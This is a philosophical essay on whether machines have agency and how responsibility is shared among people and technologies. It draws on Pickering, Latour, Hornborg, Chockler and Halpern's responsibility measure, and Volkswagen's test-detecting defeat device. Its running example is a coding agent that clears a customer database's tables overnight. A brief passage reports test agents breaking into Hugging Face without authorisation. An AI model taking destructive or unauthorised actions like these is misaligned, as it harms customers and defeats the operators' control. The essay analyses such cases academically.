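Pickering attributes agency to things but still distinguishes them from people, who act with intention. People, he says, form goals that refer to future states and then try to bring those states about. He sees no reason to think that televisions or DNA molecules do this. The historians of science Simon Schaffer and Steven Shapin pressed him to stop talking about material agency, because they thought that agency and intention go together. He disagreed. Philosophers had written about agency in nature without supposing that nature intends anything, and in 1841 William Whewell said that men, horses, water, wind or steam might do the same work.

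Pickering's example is the physicist Donald Glaser. In the early 1950s, physicists had little data on the so-called strange particles. They looked for these particles in cloud chambers, tanks of vapour in which passing particles leave trails of droplets. Glaser, at the University of Michigan, reasoned that a denser filling would give the particles more to hit. He tried various liquids and solids, but none produced anything like a track. In 1952, he built a small chamber of superheated liquid in which particles left trails of bubbles.

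Glaser wanted to use the chamber on cosmic rays, which arrive at unpredictable moments, so he wired it to an electronic detector that would set it off at the right time. No tracks appeared. He tried other triggers, including the sound of the liquid starting to boil, without success. He concluded that the tracks disappeared before the chamber could expand, and he gave up on cosmic rays. Accelerators deliver particles at scheduled times, so a chamber there would not need a trigger.

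This was a considerable concession for Glaser, who had hoped to save cosmic-ray physics because it let people work in peace, away from the big machines, which he compared to factories. He then built a chamber filled with xenon, which was dense enough for the chamber to stay fairly small. It showed nothing either, until colleagues at Los Alamos suggested adding ethylene. By 1956 serious experiments were under way, and Glaser, who had invented the bubble chamber with one graduate student and $2,000 from his university, was running a project with a salary bill of about $25,000.

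Pickering calls each failure a resistance, meaning a block on the way to a goal, and each new attempt an accommodation. He calls the whole process a "dialectic of resistance and accommodation", or the mangle, after the old device for squeezing water out of washing. Glaser and the chamber play different parts in it because only Glaser had goals. A blank photograph counts as a resistance only because he wanted tracks. But the chamber's failures changed what he wanted, so his original plans can't explain how he ended up at an accelerator.

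Pickering believes this avoids Collins and Yearley's dilemma. Before each trial, Glaser could predict no better than a sociologist whether tracks would appear. A sociologist can therefore say that the chamber blocked Glaser's plan without adopting Glaser's theory of why it did. That theory is another product of the work and can be wrong. Glaser relied throughout on an account of how bubbles form that physicists later abandoned.

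This is a better answer than the semiotic one, because the chamber's failures happened in the laboratory and not just in a text. The sociologist still depends partly on the physicists, since somebody has to be able to tell a particle track from a flaw in the photograph. A more serious weakness is that Pickering doesn't explain the resistances themselves. He says it just happened that some arrangements produced tracks and others did not. That may be enough for a history of Glaser's work, but the subscription company's customers will want to know why the agent cleared the tables, and for that they need someone who understands the program.

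### Suchman on machines among people

Pickering doesn't mind whether we call the bubble chamber an agent or a trap for the agency of particles. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied how people use intelligent machines, was more careful about attributing agency. *Re: Tucson reports* (Cole, 1997), a message to a mailing list, passes on a summary of her position at a 1997 conference. According to the summary, she held that machines have agency only as part of networks of activity that include people, and that what looks like a machine's own agency derives from the people's. She also thought it morally and politically unwise to define agency so that people and machines have the same kind.

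The claim about networks of activity fits the database case. The agent ran while everyone was asleep, but the engineer had set its task, and the tables mattered because customers had paid for something. However, a hammer's use also belongs to some human activity, as does nearly everything a machine does, so we can't use the claim to decide whether a coding agent needs a different kind of explanation from a hammer.

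Her warning about definitions is advice on how to use the word "agent". Since the word has several meanings, it is fair to consider the consequences of choosing one, but those consequences are not evidence about what a particular machine can do.

### When the machine gives a reason

Pickering contrasted people with things like microbes, televisions and machine tools. Many AI systems now state plans before they act and give reasons when asked. The coding agent's plan described rebuilt tables that did not exist yet, and its commands were steps towards creating them. In the morning, the engineer could type "Why did you do that?" and get an answer. By the wording of Pickering's test, the agent looks more like Glaser than like the bubble chamber.

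The resemblance between a system's plan and a person's intention may be superficial, because a program could print a plan and act on something else. The plan answers the objection from intention only if it guides what the system does. One way to check would be to edit the plan halfway through. If someone changes "clear the tables" to "copy the tables" and the agent clears them anyway, the plan doesn't explain that action.

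A printed plan is also a poor model of how people act. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman gives the example of a canoeist who may plan a whole descent through rapids from the bank, but has to respond to the currents once in the water. Glaser similarly kept his aim while he changed the filling, and later changed the aim. A system that runs the same failed rebuild forty times has a plan but very little of this flexibility, while one that detects the failure, stops and looks for a backup has more of it.

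To explain a system's actions by the reasons it gives, as we do with people, those reasons would have to be ones that affected what it did. A language model can read the log of a deletion it made and write a plausible motive, but so could a stranger who had no part in it. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models report their reasons reliably. People also get their own reasons wrong, so it would be unfair to demand perfect accuracy. It would be enough if we learned more about why the system acted by asking it than by asking the stranger.

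New reasons would also have to change its behaviour. Suppose the engineer tells the agent that the tables hold the only copy of the customer list, and it looks for another way to fix the bill. If this happens in many situations, however she words the warning, then giving the agent reasons is a way to prevent harm, as it might have been with the fishermen. If only one wording works, or only blocking the delete command does, the agent is closer to the larvae in how it should be explained.

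Pickering's account makes it harder to argue that the goal was never the agent's own because the engineer assigned it. He says people model their goals on what already exists around them, as Glaser modelled his new detector on the cloud chamber. Taking a goal from one's surroundings may differ in an important way from receiving it as an instruction, but employees act intentionally on instructions every day.

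None of these conditions requires the system to have experiences, and none settles the dispute between Dennett and the realists over whether it has beliefs. The objection from intention concerns what an explanation loses when it leaves out plans and reasons. That question can be answered for a given system even while philosophers disagree about its mind.

Even if some AI systems meet all the conditions, this does very little to support generalised symmetry. A speed bump has no plans, and a scallop can't be persuaded to anchor. Observers would still need one vocabulary for things that act on reasons and another for things that don't, though they would have to start using the first for some machines.

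## Does calling things agents hide the people behind them?

Alf Hornborg, an anthropologist at Lund University in Sweden, objects to actor-network theory on political grounds, while Collins and Yearley's objection concerned knowledge. He thinks people who call a machine an agent stop asking who owns it, who built it and at whose expense it runs. He calls this mistake fetishism, a term he takes from Karl Marx.

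### Money that seems to grow

Someone puts £1,000 in a savings account and finds £1,040 there a year later. The bank lent the money to a baker who needed an oven, and the extra £40 came out of what she and her staff earned by selling bread. The saver never meets them and sees only the balance, so the money seems to have grown by itself.

Marx used "fetishism" to mean mistaking a power that comes from relations among people for a power of the thing itself. His main example in *Capital* (1867) was the commodity, meaning anything that people make for sale. A coat's price seems to be a property of the coat, like its weight, but the price depends on what tailors earn and on what everyone else is making and buying. The price is real, and the mistake is only about where it comes from.

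Hornborg extends the idea to machines. He counts the Atlantic slave trade and the American cotton plantations as parts of the same system as the steam-powered factories of early industrial Britain, while an engineer would explain the factories by their boilers and pistons. He argues that modern machines save time and space for people who can afford them by using the working time and land of people who can't, and that market prices make this look like a fair exchange.

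Hornborg (2017), in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, argued that researchers can expose exploitation only if they keep subjects and objects apart. Hornborg (2021), in *Los objetos no tienen deseos* ("Objects Don't Have Desires"), developed the case against Latour in detail. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine's power depends on relations among people, such as prices, labour and ownership.
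2. Anyone who calls the machine an agent credits that power to the machine.
3. Crediting the machine hides the relations among people.
4. So we should call only sentient beings agents.

### Does a machine owe its power to people?

The claim about dependence is largely true. In *The political economy of technofetishism*, Hornborg points to exchange rates and financial strategies. If diesel became ten times as expensive relative to grain, a farmer would leave the tractor in the barn, even though its engine had not changed.

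Prices do not explain everything a tractor does, however. To explain why it tips over on a slope, we need to know its centre of gravity. Hornborg accepts this, since he says that artefacts always combine social and physical aspects. Depending on other people also can't be enough to rule out agency. The engineer in the database case depended on her schooling and her salary, but she was still the one who handed over the password.

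Calling the tractor an agent may credit it with too much, depending on what the speaker means. In the thin sense, the word implies only that the tractor makes a difference, and leaves open where its power comes from. Hornborg doubts that Latour keeps to the thin sense. In 1996, Latour published a book about Aramis, an automated transport system for Paris that never went into service. According to its cover, technological innovation has needs and desires, especially a desire to be born. Hornborg expects Latour to deny that this is anthropomorphism, but asks what else it could be.

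He also objects that the thin sense, as Latour uses it, makes everything an agent. But this weakens his charge of fetishism, because if everything is an agent, calling the tractor one can't give it credit that belongs to somebody else.

Hornborg's objection is stronger against people who shift from one sense of the word to the other. IVADO (2026), a research consortium in Montreal, warns in a symposium report that this happens with AI. AI researchers often use the word in the thin sense and philosophers in a much thicker one, and public discussion moves between the two until systems seem to make "choices" or even have "intentions". In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) argues that AI is not an ethical agent in the thicker sense, which she calls volitional. Where ethics is at stake, she recommends viewing AI as the outcome of political processes.

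### When does the word hide anyone?

Hornborg's clearest example of people disappearing from an explanation is the political theorist Jane Bennett's account of the 2003 North American power cut in *Vibrant Matter* (2010). Bennett counts electricity among the actants and concludes that individuals cannot bear full responsibility for their effects. Hornborg would trace the failure to flaws in the grid's design, and so to fallible engineers. He compares Bennett's approach to the medieval trials of insects for ruining crops.

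The criticism is fair, because Bennett does draw a conclusion about blame. But she needed a further step to reach it from the claim that electricity did something. "The agent deleted the tables" leaves out the engineer, but "The agent deleted the tables with the password that the engineer gave it" includes her and keeps the program as the subject. Experiments would be needed to show how often readers of the shorter sentence forget the engineer, and Hornborg's only evidence is texts.

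He also thinks that people find it harder to criticise technology once they see it as a form of life. If machines evolve as species do, nobody seems to have chosen them, and objecting to a new one seems pointless. This danger is real for AI, whose promoters often describe its progress as inevitable, although that description can discourage criticism even when nobody calls AI an agent.

### Why sentience?

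Even if the rest of the argument is sound, it doesn't follow that we should call only sentient beings agents, because crediting a sentient being can also hide other people. Business magazines, for example, sometimes credit a chief executive with profits that thousands of employees earned, which hides the employees.

Hornborg has a separate reason for restricting agency to living things, taken partly from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's comparison of kicking a stone with kicking a dog. The stone goes where the kick sends it, but the dog might run away or bite. Hornborg sees agency as this capacity to choose a response, and he holds that only living things can choose how to respond to signs.

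This separates dogs from stones very well, but it is less clear how it applies to the coding agent, which picks one of many possible commands when it gets an error message. In his papers, Hornborg stressed the difference between sentience and non-sentience in 2017, and between living and non-living things in 2021. These tests differ, since a bacterium is alive but few people think it feels anything. If the test is life, the coding agent fails whatever it can do, and we would need a reason to think that being alive matters more than being able to respond flexibly. There is no agreed way to apply a sentience test to a program, and the night's logs might look the same whether or not the program felt anything.

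Suppose a future coding agent had feelings. It would be an agent by Hornborg's rule, but a company would still own it, and whether it ran would still depend on prices. Calling it an agent could distract people from the company just as easily as before. So the test of sentience doesn't address Hornborg's political worry, which applies whether or not machines feel anything.

### Latour on critics who unmask

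Latour thought that accusations of fetishism were unfair in general. By the time he wrote *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), he had become uneasy about critics, including himself. He had spent years showing how scientists construct facts, and now a Republican strategist was advising politicians to stress the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour wondered whether scholars like him had supplied arguments for this strategy.

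Latour describes a critic who makes two moves. When people say that a god or a poem makes them do things, the critic tells them that the object does nothing and that they are projecting their wishes onto it. Latour calls this the fairy position. When the same people claim to act freely, the critic takes what Latour calls the fact position and explains their behaviour by something he believes in, such as economics, class or genes. Latour says the critic is always right because he never puts the same object in both positions, treating only other people's objects as projections and only his own as real causes.

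This description fits Hornborg rather well. He denies that machines have any agency, but he seems to grant it to money, which he calls the most powerful of all artefacts. He writes of tireless algorithms that arise from money and drive capitalism's damage to society and nature.

Hornborg can reply that he ascribes causal power, not agency, to money, and that this power rests on what people take money to mean. He would then be explaining machines and money in the same way, by looking for the people behind them. That answers the charge of a double standard, but if he can describe the effects of money without hiding the people who accept it, others can describe the effects of machines without hiding their owners. The remaining dispute is mostly about which word to use.

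Latour's charge is also more about critics than about fetishes. The saver was wrong about her savings account, even if the person who corrected her had a naive faith in economics.

### Following the network to the owners

Latour wants critics to assemble rather than debunk, by finding out how many people and things it takes to keep something in existence. He mentions the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up over the United States in February 2003. Until then, most people had taken the shuttle for granted as well-understood equipment. Afterwards, thousands of people searched for debris to lay out in a hall as evidence.

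The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that a piece of insulating foam had damaged the shuttle's wing, and concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Tracing the damage to the foam led the investigators to the managers rather than distracting from them, because foam had hit shuttles before and somebody had decided to keep flying.

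Studies in Latour's tradition can expose commercial power in a similar way. *Reassembling Agency* (Lee, 2025) cites Franck Cochoy's study of a grocery store, where the shop's layout and pricing technology put customers at a disadvantage when they try to work out what to buy. The study describes the shelves and price labels and also shows who benefits from them.

Hornborg's account of steam power, which leads from the boiler to the plantation, also describes a network of people and things. He comes close to acknowledging that he draws on Latour. According to the abstract on Theory, Culture & Society's *Alf Hornborg on Technology as Fetish*, he thinks that only a perspective on artefacts like Latour's can extend Marx's idea to technology. He criticizes Latour for neglecting exploitation and global inequality, so his objection is that Latour doesn't follow the network far enough.

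That complaint is harder to answer. Actor-network theory allows an investigator to go on to examine the owners, but it doesn't require her to. In the database case, she could stop at the password, having mentioned both the program and the engineer. Or she could ask why an hour's work on a safer password seemed too much, and find that the company had cut its engineering staff and kept the same deadlines. The rule of symmetry doesn't require that question. To ask it, she would need to care about who gained from the saving, and that concern comes from politics or ethics.

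### Who gets to be an agent?

Software companies have their own reasons for calling their models agents. Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that people who believe a model acts for itself may blame the model, rather than the firm that sold it, when it fails. They call avoiding liability in this way "agency washing" and fear that making AI systems legal persons would encourage it.

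Like Hornborg, they think that actor-network theory neglects power and accountability. But they hold that agency is a status people ascribe to one another, rather than sentience or anything else inside an individual, and that it makes no sense apart from accountability. Part of their evidence comes from linguistic anthropology. In some languages, such as Samoan, grammar can show whom the speaker regards as the agent.

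Timaite and Castelle applied this idea to six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s, using questions from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Some questions concern flexibility, meaning whether an agent controls its behaviour, shapes it to a purpose and anticipates how others will react. The rest concern accountability, meaning whether others evaluate what the agent does and whether it has rights and duties. All six definitions included control and purpose. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included anticipation or any form of accountability, in his case obligation. Timaite and Castelle chose the six as typical examples, so we can't tell from them how common the omission was, but the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's classic textbook was one of the five that had it.

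They are surely right that accountability isn't inside the machine. Someone who took the coding agent apart would not find its duties there. But flexibility, the other half of their scheme, depends on what is inside. One program stops when a rebuild fails and another tries again, regardless of who is watching. So their claim that agency is never a property of an individual system is true of accountability, but not of agency in the thin sense.

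The complaint about agency washing also has a problem. If agency is whatever people ascribe, a company that persuades everyone its product is an agent has made it one and hasn't misled anybody. Timaite and Castelle can avoid this because they require more than a label. They say that AI agency will become coherent only when people consistently hold such systems accountable or the law enforces it. To show how far off this is, they ask users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a present and expect one in return. The questions sound absurd, and Timaite and Castelle conclude that some "agents" on the market have little agency.

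One proposal is that regulators could license a system to act within a limited field. California, cited as an example, has both granted and revoked such permission for self-driving vehicles. The permit there belongs to the company, so an official who wants to withdraw it knows which company to notify.

Lee, working in the tradition of actor-network theory, studies how people assign agency in laboratories. He treats who acts as a question to be settled by observation. He turns "agency" into a verb, "agencing", to describe how scientists argue about how much to leave to human judgement and how much to machines, and then arrange their laboratories accordingly.

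Lee has interviewed and observed bioscientists on and off since 2011, and describes three styles of agencing, which mix in practice. In the concentrated style, biologists study a few animals in great detail, for example to learn how limbs regenerate, and want people to make the judgments. In the panoramic style, there are too many samples for anyone to know each one, so staff rely on algorithms to remove noise, although they can't always say what is noise and what is data. In the emergent style, researchers prepare data so that a machine-learning model can find patterns in it, then test the model's predictions. One computer scientist told Lee, admitting to a little exaggeration, that about 85 per cent of machine learning is work on data.

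The model in the emergent style can find patterns that nobody told it to look for, but in Lee's account people still choose the data and decide what counts as success. A laboratory that borrows a trained model also imports choices that people made elsewhere. The engineer and her manager were also agencing when they approved the unattended run, because they arranged for no human being to judge anything between midnight and morning. Recognizing their role doesn't diminish the program's. Hornborg would still find this account incomplete, since Lee pays more attention to what scientists value than to who profits from their tools.

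### Machines that exceed their orders

Early in 2026, the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story about AI as a "killing machine", illustrated with a robot's head that was half human and half metal skull. Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin replied with *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026). They argue that machines don't simply act, because people deploy them, and that a machine can frighten us the way an agent does only if it looks like one.

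Kettemann and Efferenn give the example of a bank where a statistical model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. A credit officer then considers what the model may have missed, such as a sound business whose young owner has little credit history. Developers, managers and users also affect the outcome. Responsibility, they write, "shifts, but does not disappear." They say that we tend to notice such systems only when something goes wrong, and are then tempted to see them as autonomous agents.

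They are persuasive about responsibility, but less persuasive when they play down what the machine does. They write that predictive policing software, which estimates where crimes are likely, does not decide whom the police stop. But they then write that who comes under scrutiny depends entirely on the software's outputs. If so, an account of the stops has to include the software, whatever we call its contribution.

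"People deploy them" looked incomplete after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone's authorisation. As with "they let it" in the database case, saying that people deployed the agents doesn't explain why the agents attacked that company.

Agency is also harder to dismiss as projection when a system does something its operators had tried to prevent. Timaite and Castelle object to deception experiments in which researchers instruct a model to want something that requires deceit, because the researchers are then assuming the agency they go on to find. The objection is good, but it has less force when the operators had tried to prevent the behavior.

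Exceeding orders doesn't prove intention, though, since a forest fire can also jump a firebreak. Kettemann and Efferenn could also reply that somebody left a gap in the defences, and they do ask for systems that pause and consult a person when a case is too complex. Latour quotes Alan Turing's remark that machines often took him by surprise as evidence that we do not master what we make. Turing's own, humbler explanation was that he did his calculations in a hurry and took risks. The engineer who saved an hour on the password would have been surprised for the same reason.

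## If agency is spread over a network, is responsibility spread too?

Hornborg wants to keep people responsible by denying that machines are agents. Other writers accept that agency is spread over people and things, but still want somebody to answer for what goes wrong. Kropp and Renner (2026) try to reconcile these two positions for healthcare in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*. Cordula Kropp is a social scientist at the University of Stuttgart, and Tobias Renner is a child psychiatrist at the university hospital in Tübingen.

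### Noah and the wristband

Their main example is a boy they call Noah. They composed his story from their observations, drawing on two research projects about sensors in psychotherapy, to avoid exposing a real patient's data.

When the COVID-19 pandemic reached Germany in early 2020, Noah was in kindergarten and his mother was pregnant. His family taught him to wash his hands before meals and after going outside, and he was so conscientious that everyone relied on him. Two years later, he was washing constantly out of fear of germs, and eventually he wanted his father to use a different sink. The family needed another three years to get him therapy. There they learned of a study of a smart wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability and gives the wearer a gentle impulse when stress rises. Noah could then use what he has learned in therapy to resist the urge to wash.

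The therapists hope the wristband will help Noah between their weekly 45-minute sessions. His mother wants a calmer household, while his father worries about depending on a device that nobody has fully validated.

Kropp and Renner use the story to question the idea that people act on purpose while machines run automatically. Noah started washing his hands for a reason, but later he could no longer fully control the washing. The wristband might apply fixed thresholds, or it might use machine learning to adjust them as he wears it, and they regard such adjustment as a degree of autonomous decision-making. If all goes well, the wristband will help him make conscious decisions again. They call this "co-agency", meaning agency that arises from Noah, the wristband and his therapists together and belongs to none of them alone.

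Co-agency can have effects that nobody planned. The family might learn from the wristband's signals which situations upset Noah and start avoiding them. His therapists would consider this a setback, because avoidance reinforces the fear. The therapists also depend on parents, technicians and data processing that they barely understand and cannot control. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility "cannot be attributed to discrete actors", whether human or digital, and arises in the relations among them.

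The story doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Noah's compulsion is a good reason not to blame him for washing, but his therapists were under no compulsion when they offered him the wristband. A boy's automatic behaviour also doesn't show that adjusting a threshold is anything like making a choice. Kropp and Renner use automatic behaviour in a similar way to argue against Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who think that when users, designers and artefacts act jointly, only the people have intentions. But a person who sometimes acts without intending to can still have intentions at other times.

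### Who let the wristband in?

Kropp and Renner also say that certain actors authorise the introduction of AI and that "none of those actors is AI itself". They call the organisation's decision to bring it in the decisive moment. People can deliberately change technology, they add, while technology cannot change itself, so nobody can readily delegate responsibility to it. (A wristband that adjusts its own thresholds does seem to change itself, so they presumably mean that it can't redesign itself or decide what it is for.)

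These statements conflict with their main claim, taken literally. If no discrete actor can be responsible, the hospital that authorised the wristband can't be responsible either. But they also make a weaker claim, that no single entity can fully assume accountability. This allows several people to be responsible, each for something different, and fits well with what they say about authorisation.

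Much of the rest of their argument also depends on the weaker claim. They describe responsibility as a relation in which someone, "a person or organization", answers for something by some standard, and a person is a discrete actor. They warn that therapists, technicians and families may not feel responsible because each assumes that others will take care of things. If responsibility belonged to nobody in particular, these people would be right not to feel it. One of their seven guidelines requires therapists to be able to judge a patient's progress with and without the sensor data, a requirement that each therapist meets or fails individually.

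In their *Introduction* to the same journal issue, Buddeberg and Molnár-Gábor (2026) write that attributing responsibility remains reserved for human actors. This may mean only that people do the attributing, which Kropp and Renner could accept.

Suppose the wristband misreads Noah's stress because an engineer, with little comparative data for children, used thresholds from adults. His father could ask the engineer why she used them, the therapist why he offered the device anyway, and the hospital why it approved the study. A good answer from one wouldn't excuse the other two. But the network does affect what answers they can give. If the engineer had assured the therapist that the thresholds suited children, he might have a good excuse, though he would still have to answer for his own decision.

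### Taking responsibility for a network

Kropp and Renner warn about people who leave responsibility to others. Waelbers (2011), in *Actor-Networks and Taking Responsibility*, asks whether we can take responsibility, given the social role technologies play. She draws three lessons from actor-network theory. People and technologies exert social power in comparable ways. No single person or technology determines the outcome, because agency results from interactions among many of them. The networks keep changing as people and technologies form new links and break old ones.

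These lessons describe how things happen, so they can't establish a duty on their own. We could derive one by adding the premise that people should change a harmful arrangement if they can do so without undue burden. The second lesson then becomes a weak excuse, since a therapist can take the wristband off Noah without determining everything that happens to him. The premise applies to people but not to things, because a wristband can't take on a duty, however much power it exerts.

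The third lesson would make the duty ongoing. Kropp and Renner point out that a research study might keep Noah's data on protected servers, while a commercial version could move them to an outside cloud without anyone noticing. A hospital that checked the arrangement only at the start would not know about the move.

### Adding AI to the balance of power

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) think that counting some AI systems as actors would make those systems' power easier to keep in check. On their account, society rests on a balance among people, the state and enterprises, and AI is now a fourth actor.

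They stress that this claim is about how AI functions and doesn't require AI to have a mind. In their definition, something is an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. Courts and governments came to treat corporations as actors for similar practical reasons, without supposing that they had souls.

One argument is that regulators who regard AI only as a tool will apply rules designed for products or online platforms and miss the power that AI systems themselves exert. If regulators also count AI as an actor, they can examine how each actor checks the others. People can refuse to use AI, states can ban it, and companies can limit its capabilities. AI can weaken the state by moving faster than regulation. Proposed remedies include expiry dates on AI's authority to make decisions and oversight bodies that can compel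 evidence.

One example is a fraud-detection system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, it flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims, and claimants had no meaningful way to object because staff relied on its opaque outputs. An account that mentioned only officials and claimants would leave out the system, which was an important part of what went wrong. But the department chose to use the system and can change it.

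Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recognise this. They write that AI systems can't explain themselves or promise reform, and that any legitimacy they have is borrowed from the people and institutions that use them. Calling AI a fourth actor helps to show where power lies, but they concede that it does not by itself settle who is accountable when AI causes harm. The duties still fall on the other three actors. One of the paper's remedies is to require those who deploy AI to act in the interest of the people it affects.

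If a company uses software to reject job applicants, anyone mapping how power is distributed has to decide whether to attribute this power to the company or to AI. Attributing it to AI could make the company look less powerful than it is, but only if crediting one actor with more power means crediting another with less.

### Eleven votes to none

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a measure of causal responsibility that doesn't work like that. It starts from a problem with the usual test, under which something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, no single vote passes this test, yet the votes are why Mr B won.

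They allow some changes elsewhere before applying the test. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before this vote decides the outcome. The voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), and anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

Anna is one of the eleven voters. If four of the others switch to Mr G, the score is 7 to 4, and Mr B wins whatever Anna does. If five switch, the score is 6 to 5, and her vote decides the election. So k is 5, and her degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the real score had been 6 to 5, k would have been 0, and each of the six winning voters would have had a degree of 1.

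The measure works the same way for two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment:

| Case | k | Degree for each cause | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Vote of 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Two rocks, either of which would break the bottle | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two rocks, which break the bottle only together | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The degrees lie between 0 and 1, but *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper on the measure, notes that they do not act like probabilities and, in particular, don't have to add up to 1. Adding an actor lowers somebody's degree only if it makes that person's contribution easier to do without. Anna has a degree of 1 in the close vote despite having five allies, while Suzy, with one companion, has a degree of 1/2 when either rock would have been enough.

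This is relevant to Kropp and Renner's warning. Suppose three people could have checked the wristband's thresholds, one check would have revealed the error, and nobody checked because each relied on the other two. Any one of them could have prevented the harm alone, so each omission has a degree of 1.

### Responsibility is not a pie

In 1985, Michael Zimmerman objected to talk of "sharing" responsibility because he thought it suggested a pie of fixed size, so that everyone gets a smaller slice when more people are involved. The idea that responsibility divides this way is now called the pie fallacy.

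On the alternative view, a person's responsibility depends on what her own action contributed to the outcome, how much control she had and what she could have foreseen. Other people can affect these things. If someone secretly drugs her and she becomes violent, she isn't responsible for the violence. But she is excused because she lost control, and she would be equally excused if she had swallowed the drug by accident.

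Suppose an assassin fires a deadly shot, and a second assassin's equally deadly shot strikes the victim at the same instant. Chockler and Halpern's measure lowers the first assassin's responsibility from 1 to 1/2, because either shot would have been enough. On this measure, murderers could reduce their guilt by bringing an accomplice. If it takes both bullets to kill the victim, the measure gives each assassin 1. One could argue for the opposite ranking, since each shot then only contributed to a death that it could not have caused alone.

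So two people can agree that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided and still disagree about how much each assassin has. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They also admit that it gives a voter for the winner in a 100 to 99 election the same degree as the only voter in a 1 to 0 election, although the first might protest that she wasn't the winner's only supporter. Halpern was working on another measure to distinguish the two cases.

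Compensation is a fixed sum, which may be why people picture responsibility as a pie. If the bottle was worth $100, its owner shouldn't collect $200. But having a companion doesn't always reduce what someone owes. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, which Chockler and Halpern mention, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay.

### From causing to deserving blame

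A person's action can decide an outcome without the person being to blame for it. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and the patient dies because the drug is dangerous for people with that condition. The doctor's degree of responsibility may be 1 even if he had no idea of the danger.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. It is the average of a person's degrees of responsibility across the situations she considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought his own rifle was as likely as any other to have the live bullet, each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

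The doctor's degree of blame depends on which beliefs we put into the formula. It is 0 if we use his actual beliefs, but high if we use the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer would argue for the second set, but the formula doesn't determine which one a court should choose.

They deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. They say President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to judge whether he acted wrongly we would also have to consider what else he could have done. People's actual judgments also depend on more than causation. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, point out that people sometimes hold someone responsible even when that person's contribution made no relevant difference to the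 outcome. An example might be someone who votes for a tyrant who wins in a landslide.

### Three causes of one deletion

The customer database would have survived if the engineer had withheld the unrestricted password, if her manager had refused the unattended run, or if the coding agent had not issued the command to clear the tables. Any one of these changes would have been enough, so k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1 for each of the three. The engineer's degree is still 1 if we treat the agent's command as part of the background. Including the agent in the explanation therefore doesn't reduce her responsibility or the manager's.

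Suppose, however, that a colleague had carelessly left a second unrestricted password where the agent would have found and used it. The engineer's degree of responsibility then falls to 1/2, because the deletion could have happened without her. But she doesn't seem to deserve less blame, since she knew nothing about the other password and took the same risk to save the same hour.

Her degree of blame doesn't capture this well either. If she thought there was a 1 in 50 chance that the agent would delete the tables with her password, her degree of blame is 1/50. If she should have put the chance at 1 in 5, it is 1/5. Both figures leave out how easily she could have avoided the risk, which is probably what the customers would hold against her. Protecting their records would have taken her an hour, which was worth doing even if the loss was unlikely.

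The manager's figure might be 0 if we calculate it from what he believed and it never occurred to him that the agent could reach the whole database. It might be the same as the engineer's if we use what he would have known had he read the request. Choosing between the two brings back the dispute over whether he is to blame for his ignorance.

The agent's command also has a degree of 1, but so would a faulty disk if the deletion had depended on one. Chockler and Halpern apply the measure to computer systems too, to find out which of a system's states are responsible for it meeting a specification. The measure treats people and things alike, as Callon wanted, so it can't be used to determine whether the program could owe the customers an explanation.

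## Can a machine be an agent while people stay responsible?

A theory has to treat the engineer and the program differently at some point if it is to say who owes the customers an explanation. Several philosophers think this is possible without denying that the program acts. *AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) divides agency into kinds and applies the division to a famous fraud.

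### Who did what at Volkswagen

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that Volkswagen diesel cars contained a "defeat device", the legal term for anything that disables a car's emissions controls. The device was software that used sensors to detect when the car was being tested, then adjusted the catalytic converters and valves to lower emissions. On the road it switched this equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

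The software had what Johnson and Verdicchio call causal agency, because it affected the exhaust emissions. An alarm clock also has causal agency when it goes off. Intentional agency belongs to those whose intentions start the chain of causes, such as a person who tells someone it is time to go. We might praise that person for remembering, but nobody seriously praises the clock. As far as Johnson and Verdicchio know, nobody suggested that the defeat device was responsible for the fraud, although the fraud depended on it.

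Neither kind of agency accounts for the whole fraud. The software had no reason to hide anything, and the people could not have turned the valves themselves every time somebody tested a car. So there is a third kind, triadic agency, which belongs to a user, a designer and an artefact together. The user delegates a goal to the designer, who makes an artefact that achieves it. "User" means whoever commissions the artefact, not whoever drives the car. At Volkswagen the user was top management, which wanted cars that performed well and passed the EPA's test. The engineers were the designers, and the defeat device was the artefact.

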